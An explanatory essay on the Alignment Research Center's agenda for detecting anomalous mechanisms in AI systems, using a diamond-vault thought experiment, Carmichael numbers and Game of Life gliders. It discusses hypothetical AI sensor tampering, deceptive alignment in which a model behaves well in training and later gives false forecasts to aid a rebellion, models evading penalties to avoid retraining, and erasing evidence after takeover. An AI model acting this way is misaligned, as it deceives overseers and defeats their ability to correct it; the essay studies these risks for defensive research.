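In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about causal abstraction, a method for showing that a neural network implements a particular algorithm. A researcher looks for a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. To test the map, she replaces the part of the network's state assigned to each variable with the corresponding part from a run on another input, then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

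Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues removed this limit and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal states, so the network loses no information about the input.

They also tested this on language models with a task called indirect object identification. A model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing and so could not contain the algorithm in any useful sense. The method also worked on the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

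A sufficiently flexible search for "diamond" could therefore succeed in a predictor that has no concept of a diamond. The theorem applies only when the maps can be arbitrarily complex, so it doesn't rule out every attempt at translation. As the Pythia models trained, the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler, which suggests that a simple map is some evidence that the model really implements the algorithm. But when the predictor's concepts are far from ours, the correct map may also be very complex, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for the sake of accuracy.

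Without a mapping, this choice doesn't arise. A mapping only has to agree with people's answers, while an explanation has to account for how the weights produce the forecasts, and it can fail at that whatever people believe about the diamond. But an explanation that could change from case to case could account for a hacked camera as easily as a working one, so ARC also has to restrict which explanations count.

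### Finding the explanation

ARC considered the search for explanations the main technical risk in its plan. If someone can define an explanation formally and check it automatically, finding one becomes a search problem with a measurable score. ARC uses GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, as an example. If an explanation of why "happy" and "smile" tend to appear together in its output needs no more parameters than that, training might find it alongside the model with a similar amount of compute.

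ARC believes that explanations can be larger than this. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a correlation between distant cells may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC argues that such a pattern affects the model's behaviour only if the model simulates enough cells for the pattern to turn up by chance. A search with the same amount of computation should then be able to find it. ARC presents this as plausible but has not proved it in general.

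*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post in which Christiano announced that he was leading ARC again, separates two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly everything of this sort that surprised them. The second, riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he thinks is less likely than not. He points out that it is easy to measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple type of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

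ARC has made progress on much simpler networks. Its algorithm uses the weights of a multilayer perceptron, one of the most basic kinds of neural network, to estimate the network's average output on random inputs. This takes less computation than running the network on many samples. The error bound is an average over possible weights, so the estimate for a particular trained network could be much less accurate. The algorithm does not come close to explaining why a frontier model forecasts a diamond.

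If the search for explanations fails, translation may not work either. Where ARC's ideas for finding explanations break down, it seems to ARC that gradient descent could not learn the direct translator, even with correct labels.

### Numbers that pass for primes

Even with an explanation, it may be hard to tell whether a particular forecast came about in the usual way. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its most worrying example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random number a smaller than n and computing the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

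The smallest of these is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. A number passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and if, for each prime factor p, p − 1 divides n − 1. Primes and 561 pass the test for different reasons. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 meets it through the coincidence that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a forecast of smiling faces, prime numbers to happy people, and Carmichael numbers to tampered sensors. Carmichael numbers are so rare in random samples that they hardly matter. But if someone uses the test to search for a large prime with a further property that is rare among primes and common among composite numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number, just as a search for plans that look good may return one that corrupts the sensors.

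Better tests can tell the two apart. The Rabin–Miller test looks at square roots of 1. If n is prime, the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. For n = 561, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave remainder 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 that could not exist if 561 were prime.

ARC is worried because nobody knows how to get from the Fermat test to a better one automatically. People had the weaker test for many years before they found a reliable and fast one in the 1970s. Training might likewise produce a predictor that forecasts the footage well, without producing any efficient way to tell real faces from faked ones. ARC knows of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient method can distinguish, but it put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct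 mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

That is a low figure for a premise the whole method depends on, but it concerns a guarantee for every possible case, and a detector might work on many real networks without one. A reporter would also need a way to tell the two apart. If no efficient method exists, gradient descent cannot learn to report tampering even from perfect labels, and researchers who look inside the network will not find a method either. ARC would then look for another feature that distinguishes tampering, besides the difference in mechanism. One idea is to make the sensors so hard to fool that no plan could do it by accident, and then look for signs that the system proposing the plans is trying to fool them.

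## Picking out the normal mechanism without naming it

A detector must pick out the usual mechanism behind a forecast without relying on a description such as "the diamond is really there", because nobody has matched those words to anything in the predictor. ARC's idea is to identify the mechanism by how many of the good-looking forecasts it accounts for. On the trusted set, that should be nearly all of them, so an explanation that leaves the mechanism out will fail to account for most of them. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* tries this in a toy world small enough to follow by hand.

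### Two sensors and an unseen object

In the Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell to the right and one cell down after four steps in empty space. ARC imagines scientists who cannot see the grid and do not know its rules. They have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At every step, each sensor reports whether its cell is alive.

Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this "A-B pattern" on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it is made of. (At four steps per cell, a real glider needs exactly 100 steps for the trip.)

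They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. ARC supposes that the model fills a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs what the two sensors would show. The model reproduces the A-B patterns, so something inside it should correspond to gliders.

The simplest attempt to explain the patterns treats every cell as independent of the others. A cell is then alive with probability 10% at the start, about 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. The last figure is too low, because neighbouring cells are strongly correlated by then. A more serious problem is that this calculation also makes the two sensors independent, so it cannot explain why A-B patterns are so common. ARC therefore adds a chain of events:

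1. The five cells of a glider appear in the starting grid, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell.
2. The cells in the glider's path are empty, which is fairly likely.
3. If the glider is on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through A and then, 100 steps later, through B.

Under this explanation, A-B patterns should appear on about 0.004% of steps. One way to get this figure is to multiply the probability that five given cells are all alive, 0.1⁵ = 0.001%, by the four shapes a glider cycles through as it travels. The predicted rate is forty times the rate for independent sensors but only 40% of the observed rate, partly because the explanation leaves out gliders that form later. ARC keeps the rough figure because it is enough to show the method.

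Given a new A-B pattern, a computer can check the model's run to see whether the five cells appeared (X) and nothing got in their way (Y). If both hold, the explanation covers this pattern. Otherwise, the pattern was a coincidence or had some other cause. The check uses only the model's internal variables, so the scientists can run it without knowing what a glider is, though in an example this small they could also learn that by reading the explanation.

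The check separates cases that produce identical sensor readings. If one glider passes through A and a different one passes through B 100 steps later, no glider traveled from A to B, and the explanation does not apply. The same is true if a glider crashes after passing A and a new one happens to form nearby, heading for B.

ARC suggests a version of this as a test problem for planning. An agent can insert gliders at the edge of a 100 by 100 grid with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). The agent's goal is to make the second sensor fire 200 steps after the first. It can clear the debris between the sensors and send one glider down the diagonal, or it can send two gliders timed to look like one. The second plan is a simple form of sensor tampering.

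Condition X also covers where the glider came from, so the check may reject a real glider that formed in an unusual way. ARC considers this a potentially serious weakness.

### Setting a threshold

A more complete explanation of the A-B patterns would cover several causes. ARC's illustrative figures are 0.004% for gliders, 0.0001% for coincidence, and 0.000001% for an "acorn", another pattern that could set off both sensors as it expands. If the detector accepts every pattern the full explanation covers, it will accept all three causes. The scientists need to exclude the last two, but the explanation is a long series of unlabeled calculations.

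The scientists can start by trying to explain the *correlation* between A and B, which is the excess of A-B patterns over what independent sensors would show, instead of all the patterns. On these figures, gliders cause about 97.5% of the patterns but about 99.975% of the correlation, because coincidences add nothing to it. Gliders alone are therefore enough if the scientists require an explanation of at least 99.9% of the correlation. If they required 99.9% of the patterns, they would have to include coincidences in the explanation, and the detector would accept every coincidence as a glider.

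ARC gives a general rule for the simple case of N separate reasons that produce a good-looking forecast with probabilities p₁, …, p_N on the trusted set. Some of the reasons may be bad, such as sensor tampering, and nobody knows which. But people prepared the trusted set carefully, so they can choose a small number ε and be confident that the bad reasons together make up no more than that share of the total. The detector then works as follows:

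- It considers every set S of reasons that is "plausibly good", meaning that the p_k in S add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).
- For a new input, it works out what fraction of the good-looking forecast each of these sets accounts for.
- It takes the smallest of these fractions, and flags the input if that is too low.

This works because the true set of good reasons must be one of the plausibly good sets, as long as ε is large enough. If a forecast looks good purely because of tampering, the good reasons account for none of it, so the minimum is zero. Nobody has to find out which reason was the tampering. However, the detector also treats rare but harmless reasons as suspect.

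In this invented example, there are five possible reasons for a forecast, with the probabilities below, and each new forecast is made for exactly one of them. A set can leave out a reason only if the probabilities of the remaining reasons add up to at least 1 − ε.

| Reason | Probability on the trusted set | Total without it | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | accept | accept |
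| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | accept | accept |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | accept | accept |
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.951 | accept | flag |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.999 | flag | flag |

With ε = 0.01, a plausibly good set must keep at least 0.99, so it can drop only the fifth reason. With ε = 0.05, it can drop the fourth as well. If reason 1 accounts for 60% of a forecast and reason 4 for the other 40%, the minimum is 1 when ε = 0.01 but 0.6 when ε = 0.05. So someone also has to decide how low a minimum is acceptable.

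The choice of ε depends on how clean the trusted set is. Suppose reason 5 is tampering, but the overseers are too optimistic and set ε at 0.0005. No plausibly good set can leave out reason 5, so the detector accepts the tampering. If they set ε at 0.05 to be safe and reason 4 is harmless, they get a false alarm every time reason 4 comes up. So people can apply the rule without understanding any of the reasons, but they must know roughly how often their trusted data is misleading. When ARC applies the method to recognising a real strawberry, it sets the threshold at 99.9999%, so the detector rejects convincing imitations only if they account for no more than a millionth of the effect in the training data.

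ARC also describes an extreme case in which a billion kinds of object permanence keep the diamond on camera, each with an equal share of one billionth. If ε is also one billionth, a plausibly good set can leave out any one of them, so the detector may flag an ordinary forecast. ARC considers such false alarms manageable. Overseers could use a smaller ε, or ask the AI for a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they do on the trusted set. But the verdict still depends on how finely the explanation divides up mechanisms.

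### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

ARC originally hoped to find the simplest explanation that captures most of the effect. Such an explanation might leave out acorns because mentioning them would make it longer. ARC thinks this approach works better than the other methods it had considered for steering training towards a good reporter, but not always.

One problem is that a short explanation can also cover a rare, bad mechanism without getting any longer. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, discusses such explanations in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Finding explanations* (2025). People often explain events by someone's goals. For example, there is food in the shop because competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves. Similarly, one could say that the camera will show a diamond because a very competent AI wants it to. This explanation is short and may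 account for nearly all the forecasts on the trusted set. But it also covers tampering, so it would miss the tampering just as an explanation by goals missed the change on day 50 in Filan's example.

The threshold rule checks whether *any* good enough explanation fails to cover the new case. In a real network the reasons do not form a neat list, so ARC works with sub-explanations, which keep some of the full explanation's mechanisms and drop others. If the full explanation includes the physical steps that usually keep the diamond on camera, a sub-explanation can keep those steps and drop the claim about what the AI wants, so that it does not cover the tampering. But if the full explanation contains only the claim about goals, this rule does no better than choosing the simplest explanation. Matolcsi never understood which explanations that rely on goals ARC meant to allow.

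The threshold rule has a problem if sub-explanations can be too selective. The glider explanation can be split using any fact about the new input that is rare on the trusted set, such as cell 33004 being alive and cell 40092 being dead. One part covers runs where the fact is true, and the other covers runs where it is false. The part for runs where it is false still accounts for nearly all the A-B patterns in training, but it does not cover the new one. Every input has some rare property, so the detector could end up flagging everything. In the invented example, this would be like splitting reason 1 into pieces of 0.499 and 0.001 and dropping the small piece, which contains the new input.

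The simplest explanation would avoid this, since the extra condition adds length without explaining anything. ARC instead hoped to rule out such splits by restricting the form of explanations. One option is to start with a single explanation and allow only deletions from it. The glider explanation does not refer to cell 33004, so no deletion can turn it into an explanation that applies only when that cell is dead. Another option is to count an explanation as covering any input for which its reasoning still holds, even if the input violates an assumption that the reasoning never uses. ARC found both options plausible but had not yet shown that either works.

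### When nobody can tell which reason applied

The rule also assumes that a computer can determine which reasons applied to a new input. This is easy for gliders, because the model simulates every cell, but the Fermat test shows how it could be hard. Below 10,000, there are 1,229 primes and 7 Carmichael numbers, and all of them pass the test for every choice of a. Carmichael numbers are about 0.57% of the numbers that pass, so with ε = 0.01 the threshold rule would leave them out of the normal explanation and flag all seven. To do this, the detector would have to determine whether a number passed because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number, and the test result is the same in both cases.

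Besides Rabin–Miller, ARC considers a randomised version of the AKS test, which can also tell the two apart. It replaces the powers of a number in Fermat's test with powers of a polynomial. If n is prime, n divides every coefficient of (a + X)ⁿ except the first and last. For n = 561 and a = 1, the coefficient of X³ is 187 × 280 × 559. This is not divisible by 3, and therefore not by 561, so 561 fails the test. Writing out all the terms would take too long when n is large, but the test avoids this by setting Xʳ = 1 for some small r.

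This test is so similar to Fermat's that a short recipe, such as "randomise these parts of the calculation", might turn Fermat's test into this one. If the recipe needed fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself, a training process that found the Fermat test might find this stronger test about as easily. ARC had no such recipe but thought one was plausible, particularly for AKS. Finding one would have made ARC noticeably more optimistic.

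Other calculations also depend on a hidden structure without making it explicit. For example, a determinant can show that a complete pairing between two groups exists without identifying it. ARC has not found a case where every efficient method fails, but it considers this weak evidence because the claim has to hold for every possible computation, and nobody can search properly for a counterexample until someone defines what makes two mechanisms distinct.

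If such a case arose in the vault, the predictor would in some sense not know whether the diamond was there. One could then say that ELK had not failed, because there was no latent knowledge to elicit. ARC is reluctant to treat this as reassuring. An AI that used the predictor to choose plans could still be very good at corrupting the sensors, even if nothing inside it distinguished that from guarding the diamond. Having AI systems debate the plan in front of a human judge would not help either, if the best plans come from a predictor that provides no basis for telling the two apart.

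### What ARC can explain so far

At the end of 2022, ARC was spending about a third of its effort on defining explanations, a third on using them to detect anomalies, and the rest on finding them. By 2025 it had settled on a more concrete goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes. ARC wants to estimate a neural network's average output at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. The estimate has to be *mechanistic*, meaning it comes from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this, but it gives an example. Suppose a basic analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimate would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because the analysis gives no reason to think the untested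 inputs behave like the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network always returns 1.

The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that every network has an explanation, roughly no larger than the network itself, that makes such estimates possible. A second version adds ARC's earlier hope that an algorithm can build the explanation during training, in about the same time as the training itself takes. That would roughly double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. ARC's early successes were on random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It has since launched a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights.

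Trained networks are harder, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) collects networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC tests whether it fully understands a network by "surprise accounting", which counts, in bits, the unexpected facts an explanation relies on and adds any remaining surprise about how well the network performs. For a full explanation, the total should be no greater than the amount of selection training applied to the weights.

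The smallest network ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters, handles lists of two numbers, and gets about one in 13,000 wrong. ARC explains it by checking the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), comparing some coefficients (4 bits), and noting that others are almost exactly equal (22 bits). These add up to 40 bits, which is plausibly about what training put in. ARC also believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, which handles lists of three and is right 98.5% of the time.

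ARC has not managed to explain a network with 432 parameters that handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It worked out roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons compute. One tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent one. Most of the other neurons have too many connections for the same approach to work. ARC could use what it had learned to build a better network by hand, with 99% accuracy, but not to produce an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes with sampling. It would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, a commenter claims to have computed this accuracy exactly from the weights, but the code is private, so the claim is hard to check.

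In larger models, it is also unclear which behaviors an explanation must account for and which it can take as given. Matolcsi's example is a language model that completes "Barack" with "Obama". The model learned this from its data, and there is nothing more to find in its weights. But if an explanation can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it will miss a model that behaves well only to gain power later. Matolcsi saw no way to separate the behaviors that need explaining from those that don't. He also worried that the search for explanations might waste effort on connections the model itself doesn't know, such as the theory of gravity that links falling apples to the Moon's orbit.

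In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's post, Christiano writes that ARC now has a clearer answer. It accepts unexplained facts only about the data, and aims to explain everything the model's computation does with them. It is also better if those facts are simple. That "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to state, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so a method that favours simple facts would not adopt it. Christiano acknowledges that this approach makes the plan look much more ambitious. That seems right to me, and the 432-parameter network suggests that much work remains.

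ARC has made less progress on anomaly detection itself. In a companion post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi writes that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm. To avoid arguments about what counts as an anomaly, ARC often studied an easier problem with a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one trained to give the same answers. An anomaly is then any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, and the detector has to find it without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubted that even this was feasible. A neural network and an exhaustive search of continuations may often choose the same chess move, but he could not imagine matching the network's activations to steps of the search.

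*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account of ARC's current plan, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of that plan. Work on it is mostly on hold. The researcher says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he cannot say how it would work, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic. ARC's main plan is now to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model to lower that estimate.

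He also explains why the search for explanations has to begin during training. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a trained network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would not reveal its mechanisms. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as training adds it. But he admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it in an estimate.

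Replying to comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how good estimates could do part of a detector's job without naming anything. If ARC could explain a chess-playing AI, the explanation would never contain the word "trying". But the estimated chance of winning would fall in games where the AI was not trying to win, because the explanation would include whatever normally makes it win. Similarly, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong should jump when an AI begins an attempt to take over. Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%.

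This would miss a takeover that investigators could not detect, just as a question about the footage misses a hacked camera. Christiano suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most revealing moment. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants. For the remaining cases, he expects ARC will have to return to asking what causes the patterns in people's observations.

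## What is lost when the detector says only that something is off

Suppose the vault's detector works as ARC hopes, and it flags a plan whose forecast shows the diamond on its pedestal. The operator now knows that the usual mechanism explains too little of why the forecast looks good, but she doesn't know whether the plan would lose the diamond. How much this matters depends on what she can do with a flag and how often the detector flags plans that would protect the diamond in a new way.

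### An answer and a flag

A truthful reporter would tell her whether the diamond is in the vault, and she could then ask whether anyone is hurt or has touched the camera. She can't ask a detector questions; it only produces a number for each input. That number measures how unfamiliar the mechanism is rather than how bad the outcome is, so a strange but successful defence can look more anomalous than a crude trick with the camera.

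| What happens under the plan | Truthful answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | Yes | No flag |
| The AI stops a thief by a method that never occurred in training | Yes | May flag |
| The AI feeds the camera old footage, but nobody comes for the diamond | Yes | Flag |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a fake | No | Flag |
| A thief kills the guards, takes the diamond and fakes the footage | No | Flag |

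Under the narrow standard, even the reporter may attribute an event to chance if the real cause is technology that nobody would recognise. So the operator may never learn how the theft happened, whether she uses the reporter or the detector. By choosing the detector, she gives up plainer facts, such as whether the diamond is gone and whether the guards are alive.

She could recover some of this by running several detectors, each for a different pattern in the footage. If the detector for "the diamond looks undisturbed" raises a flag and the one for "the guards look well" does not, the guards are probably fine. This doesn't require translating the AI's concepts, because people can recognize both patterns on screen. But a flag on the guards could still mean anything from an unfamiliar medical treatment to actors having replaced them.

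### Throwing plans away

The simplest response to a flag is to choose another plan. For the vault, ARC proposes that the search keep only plans whose forecasts look good and do not plausibly look good for abnormal reasons. The operator does not need to know what was wrong with the rejected plans. False alarms do little harm as long as there are plenty of other plans and it is safe to leave the vault alone in the meantime.

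Some invented figures show how this works out. A search considers 1,000,000 plans, of which 100 involve tampering. The detector catches 99% of the tampered plans and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- tampered plans flagged: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- honest plans flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- total flags: 10,098

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged plans involves tampering. But if the operator discards all the flagged plans, only one of the remaining 989,902 involves tampering. The chance that a plan picked at random involves tampering falls from one in ten thousand to about one in a million.

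But the search picks the plan with the best-looking forecast, not a random one, and a plan that controls the camera can make its forecast look as good as necessary. Suppose all 100 tampered plans look better than every honest one, and the detector has an independent 1% chance of missing each. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the search has a 63% chance of executing a tampered plan. To reduce this to 1%, the detector would have to catch about 99.99% of tampered plans. Even if it also flagged half of the honest plans, the operator would still have half a million to choose from.

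This works only if some of the plans that the detector doesn't flag would also succeed. When a robbery is under way, there may be no such plans.

### Stopping and retraining

Flags could also help against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can do harm later. ARC's example is a video predictor whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. In training, it predicts accurately in order to survive. After deployment, it starts giving false forecasts to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model produce both sets of forecasts, but the forecasts depend on the model's beliefs about the world during training and on its strategy later. If a detector picks up the difference, developers can shut the system down and retrain it on the input that caused the flag.

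Researchers disagree about whether a detector would catch this. In the comments on ARC's post, Vikrant Varma objected that deceptive reasoning may already be part of why the model behaves well in training, in which case the explanation would include it. Christiano answered with the example of a model that decides on each input whether to tell the truth or turn on people, and always decides to tell the truth in training. An explanation can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for the training behaviour. That explanation fails on the first input where the model decides to lie, so the detector flags that input.

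Matolcsi is not convinced that the two cases are distinct. A model that turns on people may still be pursuing its usual goal, like the AI in Filan's day-50 example. It may also have done small harmful things throughout training without anyone noticing, so the betrayal would not be entirely new. Christiano's answer works only if the model makes a separate decision that the explanation can hold fixed, and nobody knows whether real models do.

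If the detector catches the problem, developers still need a target for retraining. They can easily correct an ordinary forecasting error by waiting for the real footage and training on it. Here the forecast was accurate because the camera will show a diamond, so training the predictor on that footage would only confirm the forecast. Developers need to change the component that proposes plans, but a flag doesn't give them an example of a better plan. ARC acknowledges that developers may have no adequate way to supervise such inputs even after a detector flags them.

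They could penalise every flagged plan. In its 2026 account of its research, ARC hopes to flag deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task) and then train against the flags. But with the figures above, about 99% of the penalties would fall on honest plans, so the planner would mostly learn to avoid unfamiliar methods.

*Returning to ARC* also warns that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward and just try harder to avoid the penalty. If developers also retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, the model has a reason to stop them from catching it. Christiano is writing about penalties for behaviour, and a check on mechanisms should be harder to evade. How much harder depends on whether the detector stays reliable when a planner is trained against it.

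ARC notes that even temporarily shutting the system down could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations. If the AI is balancing a power grid, for example, an operator who turns it off after every false alarm may cause a blackout.

### Sending the case to a person

Another option is to have someone investigate. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests detectors meant to flag anomalous training signals so that people can investigate or discard them. Discarding is quick, but at ten minutes each, investigating the 10,098 flags in the invented example would take one person 1,683 hours, or about 42 working weeks, to find 99 cases of tampering. For half of the flags to be actual tampering, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or lower if tampering were rarer.

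The reviewer also has to recognise tampering, even in a plan too complicated for her to follow. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that even optimists about monitoring usually expect it to break down at some point, when people relying on advice they cannot trust fail to recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. They may also be unable to tell whether their AI assistants are reporting real threats or raising false alarms. A flag gives them even less information than an accusation would. The detector could list the steps of the explanation that failed, but those steps have no labels.

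In 2022, ARC outlined an easier job for the reviewer. She would judge a debate about whether tampering could have produced a given record of actions and observations, rather than determine whether an AI rebellion is happening. She could apply a very conservative standard, counting against the plan anything odd that the AI could have avoided. Christiano observed that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. But if a sensor reading is just whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, an AI that has taken over can erase the evidence.

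Any review also has to finish before the harm is done. The vault's search can check a plan before carrying it out, so there is time to ask someone. Other systems act continuously. Matolcsi points out that if a theft would be catastrophic and irreversible, the AI may not need to fool the cameras, because it knows that nobody is watching constantly. The check then has to run before each action and block the ones it flags. Every false alarm therefore causes a delay, and if a thief is already at the door, ten minutes may be enough to lose the diamond.

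### When the AI does something new and good

The 1% false alarm rate in the example was spread evenly over all the honest plans. Real false alarms would probably cluster at the times when the operator most needs a good plan.

ARC describes three ways for the diamond to look safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries but a clever defence stops them, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, the usual explanation is that nobody disturbed the diamond. That explanation does not cover tampering, but it may not cover the defence either. ARC concedes that anomaly detection "may work too well" and flag a creative solution just as it would flag sensor tampering.

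The missing explanation hardly matters on a quiet day, but during a robbery the detector may flag every plan that ends with a diamond on camera, including the ones that really protect it. The operator can then refuse them all and lose the diamond, or she can pick one without knowing whether it stops the thief or fakes the footage, a question that a reporter would answer.

Adding robberies to the trusted set would help with the kinds of defence that people can stage and check. But the owner built the AI to find defences that people would not have thought of, and the trusted set would still lack those.

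Matolcsi gives a more extreme example. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. There were no nanobots in training, and both swarms rely on new physics. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could put this on the normal side and sensor tampering on the other. He reports that his colleagues at ARC also expected false alarms in cases like this, but thought the detector would tolerate more strangeness than he did. He suspected that a robber with a slightly different drill would be enough to set it off. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful until there is an algorithm to test.

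ARC takes the criticism seriously. It publicised Matolcsi's posts on its blog, and in a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher lists false alarms in anomaly detection among the objections that concern him most.

New methods may also be the norm. Commenting on ARC's post, Vaniver argued that in typical important tasks we *want* the AI to do something for an unusual reason. If it designs a cure for a cancer that nobody could treat before, there are no past cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient can *stay* healthy for an unusual reason, such as a new drug, but should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy.

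That answer works well when the result is familiar. Vaniver thought it might not carry over to something like a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy, because nobody has ever seen one and there is no normal case to compare it with. Even in the patient's case, the detector has to separate "the patient is healthy" from everything that made her healthy.

ARC thinks a detector would be worth having even if ELK remains unsolved. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still do things that no person could. Its plan may be otherwise incomprehensible, as long as the diamond appears on camera in the usual way. When the worry is deceptive alignment, it may also be acceptable to flag all unfamiliar situations and watch the AI more closely in them. Solving ELK is harder because a solution has to give the right verdict in unfamiliar situations too.

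### A glider detector or an anomaly detector

The Game of Life gives a simpler example of the same problem. A glider gun is a pattern that sends out one glider after another. If a gun forms near sensor A, its gliders will pass A and then B, each causing an A-B pattern. These are real gliders, but ARC's explanation covers only gliders from the random starting grid, so the detector would probably report an anomaly. ARC considers this appropriate for an anomaly detector, but the scientists wanted to detect gliders.

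They could add glider guns to the trusted set if they had examples, but in the cases ARC worries about, they may not be able to get any. Guns might appear only in worlds with sophisticated AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool the people who label the data.

ARC acknowledges that if the problem can't be avoided, a detector that flags everything unusual may be useful but does not solve ELK. The argument for giving up translation is therefore incomplete. To replace a reporter, the detector must recognise one particular step in the process that produces the footage, and accept it even when everything before it was new.

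### Where the camera and the pressure plate meet

ARC believes a detector cannot isolate the diamond's safety using a single sensor. On a normal day, nobody comes, so the diamond is safe, so the camera shows it. Nothing about the image distinguishes the diamond's safety from the other causes in this chain. A detector that only looks for "the normal reason" for the image will therefore treat the whole chain as that reason, including the fact that nobody came.

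A second sensor can help. ARC's fix is to look for the *latest common cause* of the two sensors' readings, the last point that their causal histories share. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate that reports whether anything has disturbed it. On a normal day, the latest common cause is the diamond's presence on the plate, which makes it look right on camera and weigh the right amount. The same is true when a clever defence has saved the diamond. If someone has tampered with the camera and the plate separately, the latest common cause is further back, at the tamperer.

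Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Let S be 1 if the diamond is on the plate and 0 if it is not, and let T be 1 if someone is faking both readings. Suppose S and T are independent and each sensor's signal is S + T. The covariance of the two signals, which measures how strongly they vary together, is then

Cov(camera, plate) = Var(S) + Var(T).

If the owner leaves the diamond in the vault on 90% of days, Var(S) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If tampering has a probability of 1 in 100,000, Var(T) is about 0.00001. Tampering then accounts for about 0.01% of the covariance, so an explanation can omit it and still pass a 99.9% threshold.

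The method has four steps:

1. Explain why, on the trusted set, the camera and the plate tend to look right together.
2. Consider every part of this explanation that still accounts for nearly all of the effect, as under the threshold rule.
3. Keep only those that also explain why the camera looks right on the new input and, separately, why the plate does.
4. Among the ones that remain, look for one that does *not* explain why the two look right together on the new input. If there is one, flag the input.

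Step 3 keeps the detector from rejecting the clever defence. An explanation of why the camera looks right during a robbery has to include the link from the defence to the diamond being safe. To explain the covariance in training as well, it has to include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors. Any explanation that passes steps 2 and 3 therefore has both links and also explains why the sensors agree this time, so the detector accepts the plan.

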